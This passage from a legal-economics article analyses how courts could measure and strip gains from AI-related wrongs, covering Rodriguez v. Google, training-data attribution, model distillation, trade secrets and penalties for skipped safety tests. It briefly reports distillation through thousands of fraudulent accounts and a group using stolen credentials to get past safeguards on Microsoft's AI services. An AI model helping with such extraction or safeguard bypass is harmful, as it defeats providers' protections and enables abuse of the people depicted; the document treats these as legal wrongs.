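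Congress chose the opposite solution for design patents, which protect how a product looks. Since 1887, an owner claiming the infringer's profits has not had to apportion them. That rule strongly deters infringement and is easy to apply, but it would not work for a model trained on millions of works, since every owner could claim the same profits.

### Google's advertising revenue

*Rodriguez v. Google*, a privacy case in San Francisco, is the fullest recent attempt to trace a technology company's profits to data it should not have collected. Google let people switch off a setting called supplemental Web & App Activity, and led them to believe that it would then stop saving what they did in other companies' apps. It kept collecting the data in anonymised form and used it to track "conversions", cases where someone who saw an advertisement then downloaded the app or bought the product.

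In September 2025 a jury found that Google had invaded the users' privacy and awarded them $425.7m. That came to about $4 for each of roughly 98 million phones, according to Fortune (2025). The jury also found that Google had not violated California's computer-access statute, and it declined to award punitive damages.

The users' lawyers had asked for $31.15bn in damages. They valued the data at $3 per device per month, which Google had paid volunteers in the Screenwise study to let it watch everything they did online. Dinzeo and Swift (2025), in *Google loses major US privacy case*, report what the jurors told the lawyers after the verdict. The presiding juror thought that people who switch tracking off would charge much more than willing volunteers, but nobody had given the jury a better figure. The jurors also argued about a $4.6bn estimate of Google's profits without working out where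 it came from. They doubted that Google would have lost much revenue without the data, and they awarded no profits.

Before the trial, the users wanted the jury to decide on profits and Google wanted the judge to do it. After the jury refused to award any, the two sides switched positions. Judge Richard Seeborg held that disgorgement was an equitable remedy in this case, so the jury's answer was only advisory. The users then asked him for $2.36bn in net profits and an order that Google delete the data and destroy every algorithm, model and service it had created or modified with the data.

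Seeborg refused on 30 January 2026 in *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026). On the models, he reasoned that the wrong was misleading people about the data collection, not the collection itself, and that Google had since corrected its description of the setting. The users could not show that they were irreparably harmed by Google keeping the data. Google could go on making money from the data, but Seeborg saw no reason to think the jury had counted only past uses when valuing it. Google could therefore keep the data and anything it had built with it. The FTC had ordered Everalbum to destroy its models for a comparable deception, but here the damages served as the price of keeping the data.

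One of Seeborg's two reasons for refusing to award the profits was the adequate-remedy rule. The users had sought damages far larger than Google's alleged profits, and he would not give them "a second bite at the apple" just because the jury had awarded less than they wanted.

His other reason, that the estimate was unsound, would apply even in a court without that rule. The users' expert, Lasinski, began with Google's total American revenue from three advertising products. He estimated the part that came from users who had switched the setting off, and multiplied it by the percentage of revenue that Google attributed to conversions. This gave $4.14bn in revenue and, after costs, $2.36bn in profit.

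Google's expert, Langner, explained that Lasinski had misread the percentage. If an advertiser spends $100 and $55 of that goes on advertisements that lead to downloads, Google attributes 55% of the revenue to conversions. But the advertiser spent the $55 before Google tracked anything. Tracking earns money only indirectly, by persuading advertisers that their money was well spent and that they should buy more. Seeborg held that the users needed to compare what advertisers spent after seeing reports based on the data with what they would have spent if Google had not had the data for those reports.

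The two methods can produce very different figures. Suppose advertisers spend $100m with Google and $55m of it leads to sales. Without the tracking reports, they would have spent $94m. Lasinski's method attributes $55m of revenue to the data, while Seeborg's comparison attributes $6m.

Some evidence suggested that the true difference was small. Langner testified that about 80% of advertisers used another company's tracking service. The users replied that those services relied on the same data, but a Google witness had testified that advertisers could switch to one of them. The two sides also disagreed over whether some of Lasinski's figures covered the United States or the whole world. Under California law, the users had to prove Google's revenue from the wrong before Google had to prove its costs. Seeborg therefore resolved the doubts against the users and awarded no profits.

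The judges in *Sheldon* also faced uncertain estimates, and they chose a figure that would favour the owners if it was wrong. The difference is partly procedural, because MGM had accepted the burden of proving how much of the profit was its own, but it can be worth billions of dollars. Google still kept about $1.9bn after paying the damages if Lasinski was right, whereas the damages exceeded its gain if the jurors were right. A company also has little reason to measure what the data earned if it knows that doubts will count in its favour.

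Seeborg entered final judgment in March 2026 (MLex, *US judge finalizes $425.6m jury verdict against Google*, 2026). In August he denied the users' request for a new trial and Google's request to overturn the verdict (MLex, *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case*, 2026). Google had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

### Thousands of sources in one model

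The users in *Rodriguez* needed to isolate the effect of one kind of data on one kind of sale. A newspaper suing over a chatbot has a harder task because its articles are mixed with those of thousands of other owners, and the effect of removing one source depends on which others remain.

Suppose a developer trains on two archives that cover the same events. Training on either one alone would earn it an extra $40m, and training on both earns it no more. If a court asks what the developer would have lost without each archive, the answer is nothing, because it would still have had the other. The developer would then owe neither owner anything, even though it earned an extra $40m from their material.

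Now suppose the archives are useful only together, like the parts of the cave that Judge Thomas feared separate owners could wall off. If the developer lacked either one, it would lose the whole $40m, so each owner can claim $40m and the developer owes $80m. Bensen notes the same danger in patent law, where someone who infringed several patents in one product could have owed their entire profit to each patent owner.

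The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is a standard way for economists to divide a joint gain. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds when contributors are added one at a time, in every possible order. With the overlapping archives, whichever comes first adds $40m and the other adds nothing, so each averages $20m. With the archives that are useful only together, the first adds nothing and the second adds $40m, so each also averages $20m. The shares always add up to the total gain, and each owner's share reflects the chance that someone else could have supplied the same thing.

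Calculating each source's value exactly requires knowing how the developer would have done with every possible combination of sources. Two sources have four combinations, counting the one with neither, but twenty have more than a million, and the developer would have to train a model on each combination. Researchers therefore use approximations. It would be simpler for a court to hear the owners together, measure the effect of all the unlicensed material at once, and leave the owners to divide the award, since only the total matters for deterring the developer.

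The developer's own contribution also makes profits hard to trace, because training combines the text with engineers' skill and a great deal of computing power. *The Disgorgement Remedy of Design Patent Law* sets out a two-step method. The court first works out how much better off the wrong made the defendant, which is the most the court may take. The defendant may then keep a share if it could not have made some of that money without its own resources.

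In the archive example, the most a court could take is the $40m of extra profit. The developer would reply that the archive was worth $40m only because the developer had good engineers and thousands of chips. Any allowance for these contributions would leave it better off than if it had obeyed the law, even though the owner caught it, sued and won. If the court let it keep half, for example, it would pay $20m and keep $20m.

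The play's owners made a related complaint in *Sheldon*. The court had deducted the cost of the actors and directors to reach the net profit, and then credited MGM for their contribution to that profit. The Supreme Court accepted this for the film. Under the same approach, an AI developer would get credit for its engineers twice, first as an expense and then as a reason to keep part of the profit. The second credit has some logic, since a business that hires well expects to earn more than it pays in salaries. But it is hard to justify for a deliberate wrong, because the skill went into exploiting something the wrongdoer knew it had no right to use.

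### Gains outside the accounts

A court that takes only net profit gets nothing from an AI developer that runs at a loss, but the developer can still be better off for having broken the law. If it lost $500m and would have lost $560m without the unlawful data, the data were worth $60m to it.

The US Supreme Court recognised this in a patent case in the 1870s. Railways had used a patented machine for mending worn rails, and the Court counted the money they saved as profit even if their businesses were losing money overall. The same reasoning would suit an unprofitable AI company, provided that the court asks how much more the company would have lost without the taken data.

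The gain may instead be a higher company valuation. The New York Times relies partly on OpenAI's valuation, and Musk's economist put a value on the defendants' gains that no court has tested. A valuation is a forecast of future profits, so a court that took a share of it now and a share of the profits later would take the same money twice. If the forecast proved wrong, the court would have taken a gain that was never made. Founders and early investors can still sell shares at that price, so the gain is real to them. A court could avoid judging the forecast by awarding the data's owner shares in the company instead of cash, but it would still have to decide how much of the company's value came from the data.

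Profits can also appear in another company's accounts. The Supreme Court's decision in *Dewberry Group, Inc. v. Dewberry Engineers Inc* (2025) concerned two unrelated property businesses with the same name. Dewberry Engineers owned the trademark. Dewberry Group, which belonged to the developer John Dewberry, agreed in 2007 to limit its use of the name but later broke the agreement. The lower courts found the infringement wilful and in bad faith.

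Dewberry Group had no profits to take, and its tax returns showed losses for decades. It provided management, legal and marketing services to about 30 companies that John Dewberry also owned, each of which held a property, and it apparently charged them less than the market rate. The property companies made tens of millions of dollars. The trial judge treated them and Dewberry Group as one business and awarded Dewberry Engineers nearly $43m, the property companies' profits for the years of infringement.

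The Supreme Court unanimously set the award aside. Trademark law lets a trademark owner recover the "defendant's profits", and Dewberry Engineers had sued only Dewberry Group. Justice Kagan wrote that separately incorporated companies are legally separate, even if they have the same owner. Courts can ignore that separation in some circumstances, especially to stop people using it to hide fraud, but Dewberry Engineers had not tried to prove that any applied.

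The Court left open whether a judge may look beyond a company's accounts to determine its true gain. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the decision but wrote separately to stress that courts need not accept "clever accounting". One approach would be to treat the defendant as having received the fees an independent customer would have paid. Suppose an AI laboratory trains a model unlawfully and licenses it to its parent company for $50m, when an independent customer would have paid $200m. The laboratory reports a loss, but a court could treat the missing $150m as its gain without taking any of the parent's own profits.

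The Copyright Act similarly refers to the profits of "the infringer", so a copyright owner would probably face the same rule. She can avoid this problem by suing every company that took part in the copying, as the Times did when it sued Microsoft along with OpenAI. That does not work against an affiliate that only collects the money. The rule gives corporate groups a reason to train models in one company and earn the profits in another. This would weaken disgorgement but not damages, which depend on the owner's loss.

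### What experiments show

Whichever company earned the money, a court needs to know what the unlawful data contributed. Researchers have started to test this by comparing models with and without certain material.

In a 2025 working paper, Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj studied Books3, a collection of pirated books that circulated among AI developers. They gave GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models passages from 12,916 books with a character's name removed and asked them to fill in the name. The models did significantly better on books in Books3, and the improvement was larger for less popular books. Popular books might be both more likely to appear in Books3 and easier to answer questions about, so Jia and Nagaraj used the uneven spread of publication years in the collection to separate the effect of inclusion from the effect of popularity.

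This is good evidence that access to a pirated book helps a model answer questions about that book, particularly when little else online discusses it. But it does not show how many more subscriptions the developer sold, since few customers pay for a chatbot to fill in names from obscure novels.

De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues came closer to measuring general ability by training Norwegian language models with and without publishers' material. Adding books and newspapers tended to improve the models across a range of tasks, but fiction seemed to make them worse. Fan and colleagues found that leaving out websites that had asked not to be crawled made almost no difference to a small model's general knowledge, though leaving out major publishers made it worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research. The value of unlicensed data therefore seems to depend heavily on the subject,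 and a single percentage for "books" or "news" would award some owners too much and others too little.

Another approach is to train a model lawfully from the start. In 2025 Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They used it to train two models with seven billion parameters each, which performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. Meta had trained those on unlicensed text with similar computing power. Developers accused of infringement could cite this result to argue that unlicensed data added little. Owners could reply that Llama 2 dates from 2023, and that a developer selling a model two years behind its competitors would lose most of its customers.

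Data attribution methods try to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples without retraining the model for each one. The standard test is to predict how the model's output would change if some examples were missing, then retrain without them and compare the results. Ilyas and Engstrom wrote in 2025 that, for large neural networks, the predictions of existing methods often correlated only weakly with the true effect. Their own method's predictions came close to a perfect match in their tests, but the models were much smaller than commercial ones, and the method has to work back through the entire training run.

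Researchers have also found that the training examples that most influence a model's answer need not contain that answer. Chang and colleagues traced the answers of an eight-billion-parameter model through 160 billion tokens of training text. An ordinary keyword search was better than their method at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. If a chatbot reports something that appeared in a newspaper, many other texts may together have influenced its answer more than the newspaper's own article did. A court would have to decide whether to divide the profit by influence or by content, and the two kinds of text would have different owners.

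Developers run experiments before they choose their data, and the data's owners can demand the results in litigation. These results need careful reading. When authors sued Meta over its Llama models, Meta relied on an expert's finding that a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06%, a difference it dismissed as noise. But a test that cannot detect the effect of one book does not measure the effect of a whole library. If each book improved performance by a thousandth of that amount, and the effects simply added up, 100,000 books would improve it by 6%.

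All of these methods measure how well a model performs, but courts need a sum of money. In *Rodriguez*, Lasinski missed the step from one to the other. A slightly better model might earn nothing extra if customers cannot tell the difference, or a great deal more if it overtakes a close competitor. To estimate the extra earnings, a court would need evidence about customers as well as models, such as how sales changed when the developer or its competitors released a better version.

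### One hundred thousand books

Suppose a developer has $2bn in revenue and makes a net loss. It trained its model on 100,000 unlicensed books, which made up 1% of the training text. Experiments and sales figures suggest that it would have earned 3% less revenue without the books. A licence would have cost $3,000 a book.

| How the court measures the gain | Calculation | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
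| Net profit | The developer made a loss | Nothing |
| Share of the training text | 1% of $2bn | $20m |
| Effect on revenue | 3% of $2bn | $60m |
| Saved licence fees | 100,000 × $3,000 | $300m |

Each measure depends on a questionable assumption. The first treats a company that spends all its income on growth as if it had gained nothing. The second treats every word as equally valuable, so a page of a textbook counts the same as a page of advertisements. It also takes a share of revenue instead of profit, and if the court deducted the developer's costs first, the award would again be zero.

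The third measure comes closest to the developer's true gain because it compares the developer's position with and without the books. It also works for a company that makes a loss, since the extra $60m reduced the loss. But the court should deduct the cost of serving the extra customers. If that was $20m, the gain was $40m.

The fourth measure assumes that the developer would have bought all the licences. But the books brought in only $60m, so it would have done without them rather than pay $300m. The most it would have agreed to pay was $60m, or $600 a book. A court that imagined a negotiation between willing parties could not arrive at $3,000 a book unless the books were worth more than $60m to the developer. They might have been, for example because they helped it to train later models.

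The measures also differ in how well they deter. Before the cost of serving customers, the developer gains $60m by taking the books instead of doing without them. An award of $20m would not deter it even if it was certain to pay. An award of $60m would deter it only if it was certain to pay, while an award of $300m would deter it at a 20% chance of paying. Statutory damages at the ordinary minimum of $750 a book would total $75m if every owner had registered in time, and would deter it at an 80% chance. The $60m measure is the most accurate, but the $300m measure deters best because it overstates the gain.

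Judges could narrow this gap by following the appeal court in *Sheldon* and choosing a figure at the top of the plausible range. If the experts put the effect on revenue at between 1% and 5%, a court that chose 5% would take $100m, which is enough to deter the developer if its chance of having to pay is at least 60%. This approach would also give the developer a reason to produce its own experiments, since better evidence could only bring the figure down. Under the burden of proof Seeborg applied in *Rodriguez*, by contrast, the developer would do better to keep the range wide.

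### Credit for the lawful alternative

The with-and-without comparison gives the developer credit for what it would have earned lawfully. Whether the developer deserves that credit is disputed, and courts have answered differently for different wrongs.

The UK Supreme Court refused the credit in *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners* (March 2025). Badri Patarkatsishvili, a Georgian billionaire, died in 2008, leaving assets that his family needed help to find and recover. The defendants were pursuing this work for a business to which they owed a duty of loyalty, but they left and took it for themselves. The trial judge put their profits at about $179m and let them keep a quarter for their work and skill, so they owed about $134m.

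The defendants argued that they should not have to give up money they would have made anyway if they had behaved properly. The justices unanimously dismissed their appeal. Lord Briggs, who wrote the main judgment, held that people in a position of loyalty must hand over any profit they make from it without permission, whatever they might have earned otherwise. Some of the justices would have given more weight to what caused the profit.

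The rule is strict because loyalty is hard to supervise, and people would have a reason to be disloyal if they could keep the profits by telling a plausible story about what else might have happened. Most AI developers owe no such duty to the people whose text they copy. The rule would fit a case where a hospital trusted a company to manage its patient records and the company secretly trained its own model on them. Even then, under *Rukhadze*, the court could allow the developer something for its work.

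Patent infringement also involves using another's property without any relationship of trust, but the Supreme Court took the opposite approach to it in 1888. In a passage that Hughes quoted in *Sheldon*, the Court defined the infringer's profit as the advantage it gained from the invention over other means that were open to the public and would have given an equally good result. If another method would have done just as well, the infringer owed no profits, and the patent owner could claim only damages. Canada's Supreme Court reached such a result in 2004. Percy Schmeiser, a farmer, had grown canola containing Monsanto's patented gene, which protects the crop from a weedkiller. The court found that he had made no profit from the invention because he had not used the weedkiller and had sold the crop for the same price as ordinary canola.

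If courts applied this approach to AI, the Common Pile would be important evidence. The better a model trained on open text could have performed, the less a developer would owe for using unlicensed text. But the developer would have to show that the alternative was available to it at the time. American courts are lenient about this when they calculate a patent owner's lost sales. Bensen describes a case in which the infringer needed only two weeks to devise a lawful way of making a food additive, but did so some 17 years after the infringement began. The court still held that the lawful method had been available all along, so it denied the owner its lost profits and awarded a 3% royalty. A developer that had never assembled an open dataset could likewise argue that it would have done so if it had known the law.

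The credit can shrink the award almost to nothing when the lawful alternative was cheap. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, but not keep a library of pirated copies. A developer that pirated the 100,000 books could then argue that its lawful alternative was to buy one copy of each. At $30 a copy, this would have cost $3m plus scanning, and produced the same model and the same revenue. Measured this way, the developer gained about $3m from piracy, not $60m. If a court could take only that amount, a developer that was not certain to be caught would expect to save money by pirating the books.

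The $3m figure accurately measures the gain, so a court that wanted to discourage piracy would need a different remedy, such as statutory damages. Refusing the credit altogether would also deter piracy, but it would take all $60m of revenue from a developer that saved $3m, which would be hard to justify for courts that don't regard disgorgement as punishment. As a compromise, a court could allow the credit only for an alternative that the developer can prove it had ready to use at the time, and resolve doubts against a developer that knew the copying was unlawful. A developer that had already priced the printed books and chose the pirated ones to save money could easily prove it had an alternative, and would owe $3m.

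## Unlawful use of a model and bypassed safeguards

A developer that trains on a rival's model may save years of research, while one that pirates books saves the price of the books. Copyright law may not protect what the developer takes from the model. The rival may also struggle to prove a loss, because it still has its model and, at least at first, its customers.

### Training on a rival's answers

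Distillation, a common technique, is training one model on the outputs of another. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The disputes concern companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but said customers may not use its outputs to build imitations of its frontier models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*.

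According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million in about six weeks, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused those four companies, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use,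 according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

The agencies describe the gain as shorter development times and lower spending. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6m misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. GPT-5 reportedly cost more than $2bn to develop, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. A distiller saves what it would have spent to reach the same ability lawfully. This is not the difference between those two figures, since its model may be weaker and it may have done much of the work itself. Some companies would not have spent the money at all. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress, according to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation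 in 2023, before it was useful* (2026).

American developers have mostly taken these complaints to the government. A Chinese compliance specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) said that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Copyright is a weak basis for a claim because a federal appeals court held in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether distillation is theft or only learning. The industry is divided. In July 2026 Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers to use targeted legal and commercial rules against unlawful extraction and leave ordinary distillation alone.

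The same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions over stolen intellectual property in Chinese models could follow within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Such sanctions depend on diplomacy, not on the victim's loss or the wrongdoer's gain. Uren notes that in June the government held back from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, to avoid angering Beijing.

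American courts may be able to hear claims against some of these companies. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. MiniMax* (2026), the judge in Disney's copyright suit found that MiniMax's application for an American trademark was enough, at an early stage of the case, to establish jurisdiction over the company. Collecting any award is harder unless the defendant has assets in the United States. Alibaba, which has American operations and a New York stock listing, is more exposed than a start-up with neither.

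### The cost a thief avoids

Companies have turned to trade secret suits to stop rivals from taking their technology, partly because other intellectual property law gives AI little protection, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner can recover its loss plus any unjust enrichment not already counted in that loss, or ask for a reasonable royalty instead. If the taking was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount.

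Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that enrichment includes development costs that the taker avoided. In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services* (2020), employees of Tata, an Indian technology company, were working for a customer of Epic, a hospital software maker, when they downloaded thousands of Epic's confidential documents without permission. Tata used the documents to compare Epic's product with its own. The Chicago appeals court upheld an award of $140m for Tata's head start, measured by the research costs it had avoided, although Epic had not shown that it lost any sales. The courts rejected a further $100m for other uses of the documents because nobody had shown any.

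In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the New York appeals court threw out a $285m award of avoided costs. Syntel, a former subcontractor of TriZetto, which makes software for health insurers, had used TriZetto's trade secrets to compete with it for work on that software. TriZetto's lost profits were only about $8.5m. The judges accepted that avoided costs might be recoverable in another case, but rejected them here because TriZetto still had its secrets, the secrets had kept their value, and an injunction barred Syntel from using them. The Chicago case applied Wisconsin law and the New York case applied federal law, but the two statutes are worded similarly. In 2022 the appeals court in Philadelphia approved $8.8m in avoided costs, tripled to about $26m, against a Chinese glass company.

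Suppose a developer would have to spend $300m to build a capability itself, but takes a rival's secrets instead. The rival loses $10m in sales.

| What the court awards | Payment | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's loss | $10m | Even certainty is not enough |
| The owner's loss, tripled | $30m | Even certainty is not enough |
| The loss and the avoided cost | $310m | 97% |
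| The loss and the avoided cost, doubled | $620m | 48% |
| The loss and the avoided cost, tripled | $930m | 32% |

The doubled figure matters because in *Epic* the Chicago judges held that the Constitution limited punitive damages to the amount of the compensation.

The New York court has a good answer when an injunction comes early and works. If the developer must stop using the secrets and build the capability itself, it spends the $300m anyway, and an award of avoided costs makes it pay twice. But an injunction cannot take back the time the developer gained by using the secrets. It also works badly against a foreign company that ignores American courts, or against a developer that has already trained a model with the secrets, unless the court orders the developer to delete the model.

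Avoided cost also matters when the developer gives its model away. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model for anyone to download. A court would find little profit to take from these downloads, but the developer may still have saved a lot of money.

A distiller could reply that it took no secret, because the provider shows its model's answers to every customer. The federal statute also treats reverse engineering (studying a product to work out how it functions) as lawful. But in 2020 the appeals court in Atlanta considered a company that had used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a rival's public website. The court held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could lawfully look up a few. A provider could make the same argument about millions of exchanges with its model, especially if the distiller lied to get its accounts.

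When an employee takes trade secrets to a new job, the owner must also link the secrets to the new employer to recover from it. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher, alleging that he had admitted in writing to taking secrets about its Grok models before joining OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI then sued OpenAI, but a judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. In July Apple accused OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking secrets to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. If Apple proves its case, the main gain to value would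 be the time OpenAI saved.

Model weights are a clear example of a trade secret. When they are stolen, which remedy is larger depends on what the thief does with them. If a competitor uses them privately, it saves the cost of training while the owner may lose little, so disgorgement may exceed damages. If the thief posts them online, the secret is lost, and the owner may lose much of the model's value while the thief earns nothing. Disgorgement would then recover nothing, and an individual thief could not pay the damages, so the threat of prison probably matters more.

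### Breaking a promise for profit

A provider can also sue a distiller for breaking terms of use that the distiller accepted. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that such claims can restrict training even where copyright law permits it, although defendants may raise pre-emption here too. To claim ordinary contract damages, the provider would have to show which customers it lost because the breach improved the distiller's model.

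Under section 39 of the Restatement, if someone profits from deliberately breaking a contract and damages would not adequately protect the other party, that party can claim the profit instead of damages. Damages are usually inadequate if they would not buy an equivalent of what was promised. The profit includes money saved by the breach, but a breach counts as profitable only if it leaves the defendant better off than performing the contract would have, even after paying damages.

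Distillation fits the American rule in section 39 well. The breach is deliberate, the saving may be large, and no provider can buy a substitute for a competitor's promise not to copy its model. Section 39 is also easier to satisfy than Lord Nicholls's test in *Blake*, which is reserved for exceptional cases. A provider that could prove fraud might not need section 39, since courts have long made fraudsters give up their profits.

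American courts have rarely applied section 39. The Supreme Court relied on it when it ordered Nebraska to give up part of its gain from Kansas's water, but Justice Scalia dissented and called modern Restatements "of questionable value". Section 39 can also be hard to apply in practice, because a developer that buys logs of users' conversations with a model may never have accepted the provider's terms. Uren describes a grey market in which intermediaries resell access to American models and sell such logs to Chinese developers.

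Providers could avoid some of the difficulty by fixing damages in advance. The social network X's terms set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects beyond a daily limit. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would cost $240,000, too little to deter anyone who was saving millions of dollars. A much higher rate would be a deterrent, but American courts treat a sum out of proportion to any likely loss as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

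Disgorgement and damages differ less when the owner is willing to sell permission. Meta, for example, publishes the weights of its Llama models but requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. If such a company used Llama without asking, and Meta would have charged $20m, Meta's loss and the company's saving would both be $20m. In a 2017 case over document software that its owner offered free on certain conditions or for a fee without them, a federal judge in California let the owner measure its damages by the price of the paid licence. Disgorgement matters more if the owner would have refused permission.

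The remedies for a forbidden use depend on whether it only breaches the contract or also infringes copyright. In 2010 the federal appeals court in California considered a program that played the game World of Warcraft automatically, against the game's terms. The court held that breaking a term infringes copyright only if the conduct involves something copyright controls, such as copying. A company that uses a licensed model for a forbidden purpose, such as surveillance, may therefore have broken its contract without infringing copyright. The owner could then claim neither statutory damages nor profits under the Copyright Act.

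### Getting past a digital lock

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as encryption or a password system. The appeals court in California does not require the circumvention to have led to any infringement, but the Federal Circuit, which mainly hears patent appeals, requires a reasonable connection to infringement. The appeals court in New York has refused to accept fair use as a defence to circumvention, so a developer that wins on fair use there could still owe money for bypassing access controls to obtain its data.

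Under section 1203, anyone injured by the circumvention can sue, including websites that host other people's writing. The claimant can recover either actual damages plus the violator's additional profits, or statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention. A judge can triple the award if the violator commits another violation within three years of a judgment. The judge can also order the destruction of any device or product involved in the violation. It is unsettled whether "product" includes a model trained on material obtained through circumvention.

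The developer in the archive example would lose its $40m of extra profit if a court counted 16,000 acts at the highest rate of $2,500, or 200,000 at the lowest rate of $200. But if the developer broke one lock and copied the whole archive, the court might count a single act and award at most $2,500, so the owner would do better to claim the profits. When there are many acts, the total can become absurd. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection companies, alleging that the collectors had got around Google's controls to copy Reddit posts from Google's search results. Reddit said the collectors had reached almost three billion results pages in two weeks. At $200 a page, the award would be about $600bn.

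Google also sued one of those companies, SerpApi, in December 2025. In September, record labels had added a similar claim to their case against Suno, a music generator, alleging that it bypassed YouTube's protections to copy recordings. In these suits, the plaintiffs must prove that a real barrier existed.

Ziff Davis, whose unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI failed, had no such barrier on its websites. They used robots.txt, a file that asks automated programs to stay out of some or all of a site, and Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's program ignored the request. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed the section 1201 claim, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, as Barry Sookman recounts. The file does not control access to the pages, because a program can read them without a password or key, and ignoring the file is not circumvention.

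Ziff Davis then tried to amend its complaint to allege that OpenAI had encouraged publishers to rely on robots.txt, found that obeying the file hindered its work, and reconfigured its program to bypass it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused the amendment as futile because, by Ziff Davis's own account, the file worked only if the program's maker chose to obey it. The allegation that OpenAI knowingly ignored the request made no difference. Under this statute, then, a publisher that only asks programs to stay out can recover neither its losses nor the defendant's gains. Publishers now have more reason to put their articles behind passwords, which also keeps out readers and small researchers.

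The same request has more legal force in Europe. Utsunomiya and colleagues note that the EU's copyright exception for automated analysis does not apply if owners have opted out in machine-readable form. A developer that ignores such an opt-out may therefore infringe copyright there. In the United States, the publisher would have to prove that the copying itself was infringement.

Section 1201 is also a poor fit for the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, because those safeguards limit what the model does, not who can read a copyrighted work. Microsoft still included a claim under the statute, along with computer fraud and other claims, in a suit made public in January 2025. Microsoft accused a group of using stolen customer credentials to get past the safeguards on its AI services and selling that access to people who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.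 The sellers' fees were probably small compared with the harm to the people in the images. A court that took only the fees would leave those people uncompensated, and a seller who expected to be caught half the time would still expect to profit.

### A safety test that nobody ran

In the 1880s New Orleans paid a firemen's association to protect the city. The association saved about $40,000 by supplying fewer men and horses and less hose than it had promised. The city sued after the contract ended, but could not show that any fire had done more damage as a result. In 1891 the Louisiana Supreme Court awarded it nothing. Section 39 would now let the city claim the saving.

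Suppose an AI developer publishes a safety plan that includes two months of tests for dangerous abilities. It skips the tests, saving $20m, and earns another $60m by launching early. The model turns out to be harmless, so nobody has lost anything and damages are zero, yet the developer is $80m better off. A customer whose contract required the tests could use section 39, like the city. A member of the public probably could not claim the $80m, because the developer violated none of her rights.

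The remaining option is penalties, which the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (due to take effect in January 2027) all allow.

| Law and duty | Highest penalty | Does the law tell officials to consider the gain? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same, but the lower figure for small companies | Yes, as one factor |
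| EU AI Act, banned uses | 7% or €35m, whichever is higher, but the lower figure for small companies | Yes, as one factor |
| California, SB 53 | $1m per violation | No, only the severity |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | No |

The European factor covers "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided" through the violation. It can raise a fine, but does not require the fine to exceed the benefit. The separate article on general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic make, does not mention this factor. Under that article, the Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and keep the fine proportionate. The Commission could treat the gain as part of that judgment.

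In the example, the maximum Californian penalty for one violation would leave the developer $79m better off. The maximum European fine for a developer with worldwide turnover of $10bn would be 3% of that, or $300m, so a 27% chance of paying it would be enough to deter the developer. A developer with turnover of $1bn would pay at most $30m and still gain $50m. The cap rises with the company's turnover, which may have little to do with how much it saved.

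Even a penalty based on gain would be hard to apply under SB 53, because large developers write their own safety plans under that law. A developer may weaken its plan if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that skipped tests promised in its plan could therefore argue that it had a lawful alternative, since it could have removed the tests from the plan and launched on the same day. Compared with that alternative, it gained almost nothing by breaking its promise, apart from avoiding embarrassment. Disgorgement of the extra profit works only if the law itself requires the tests.

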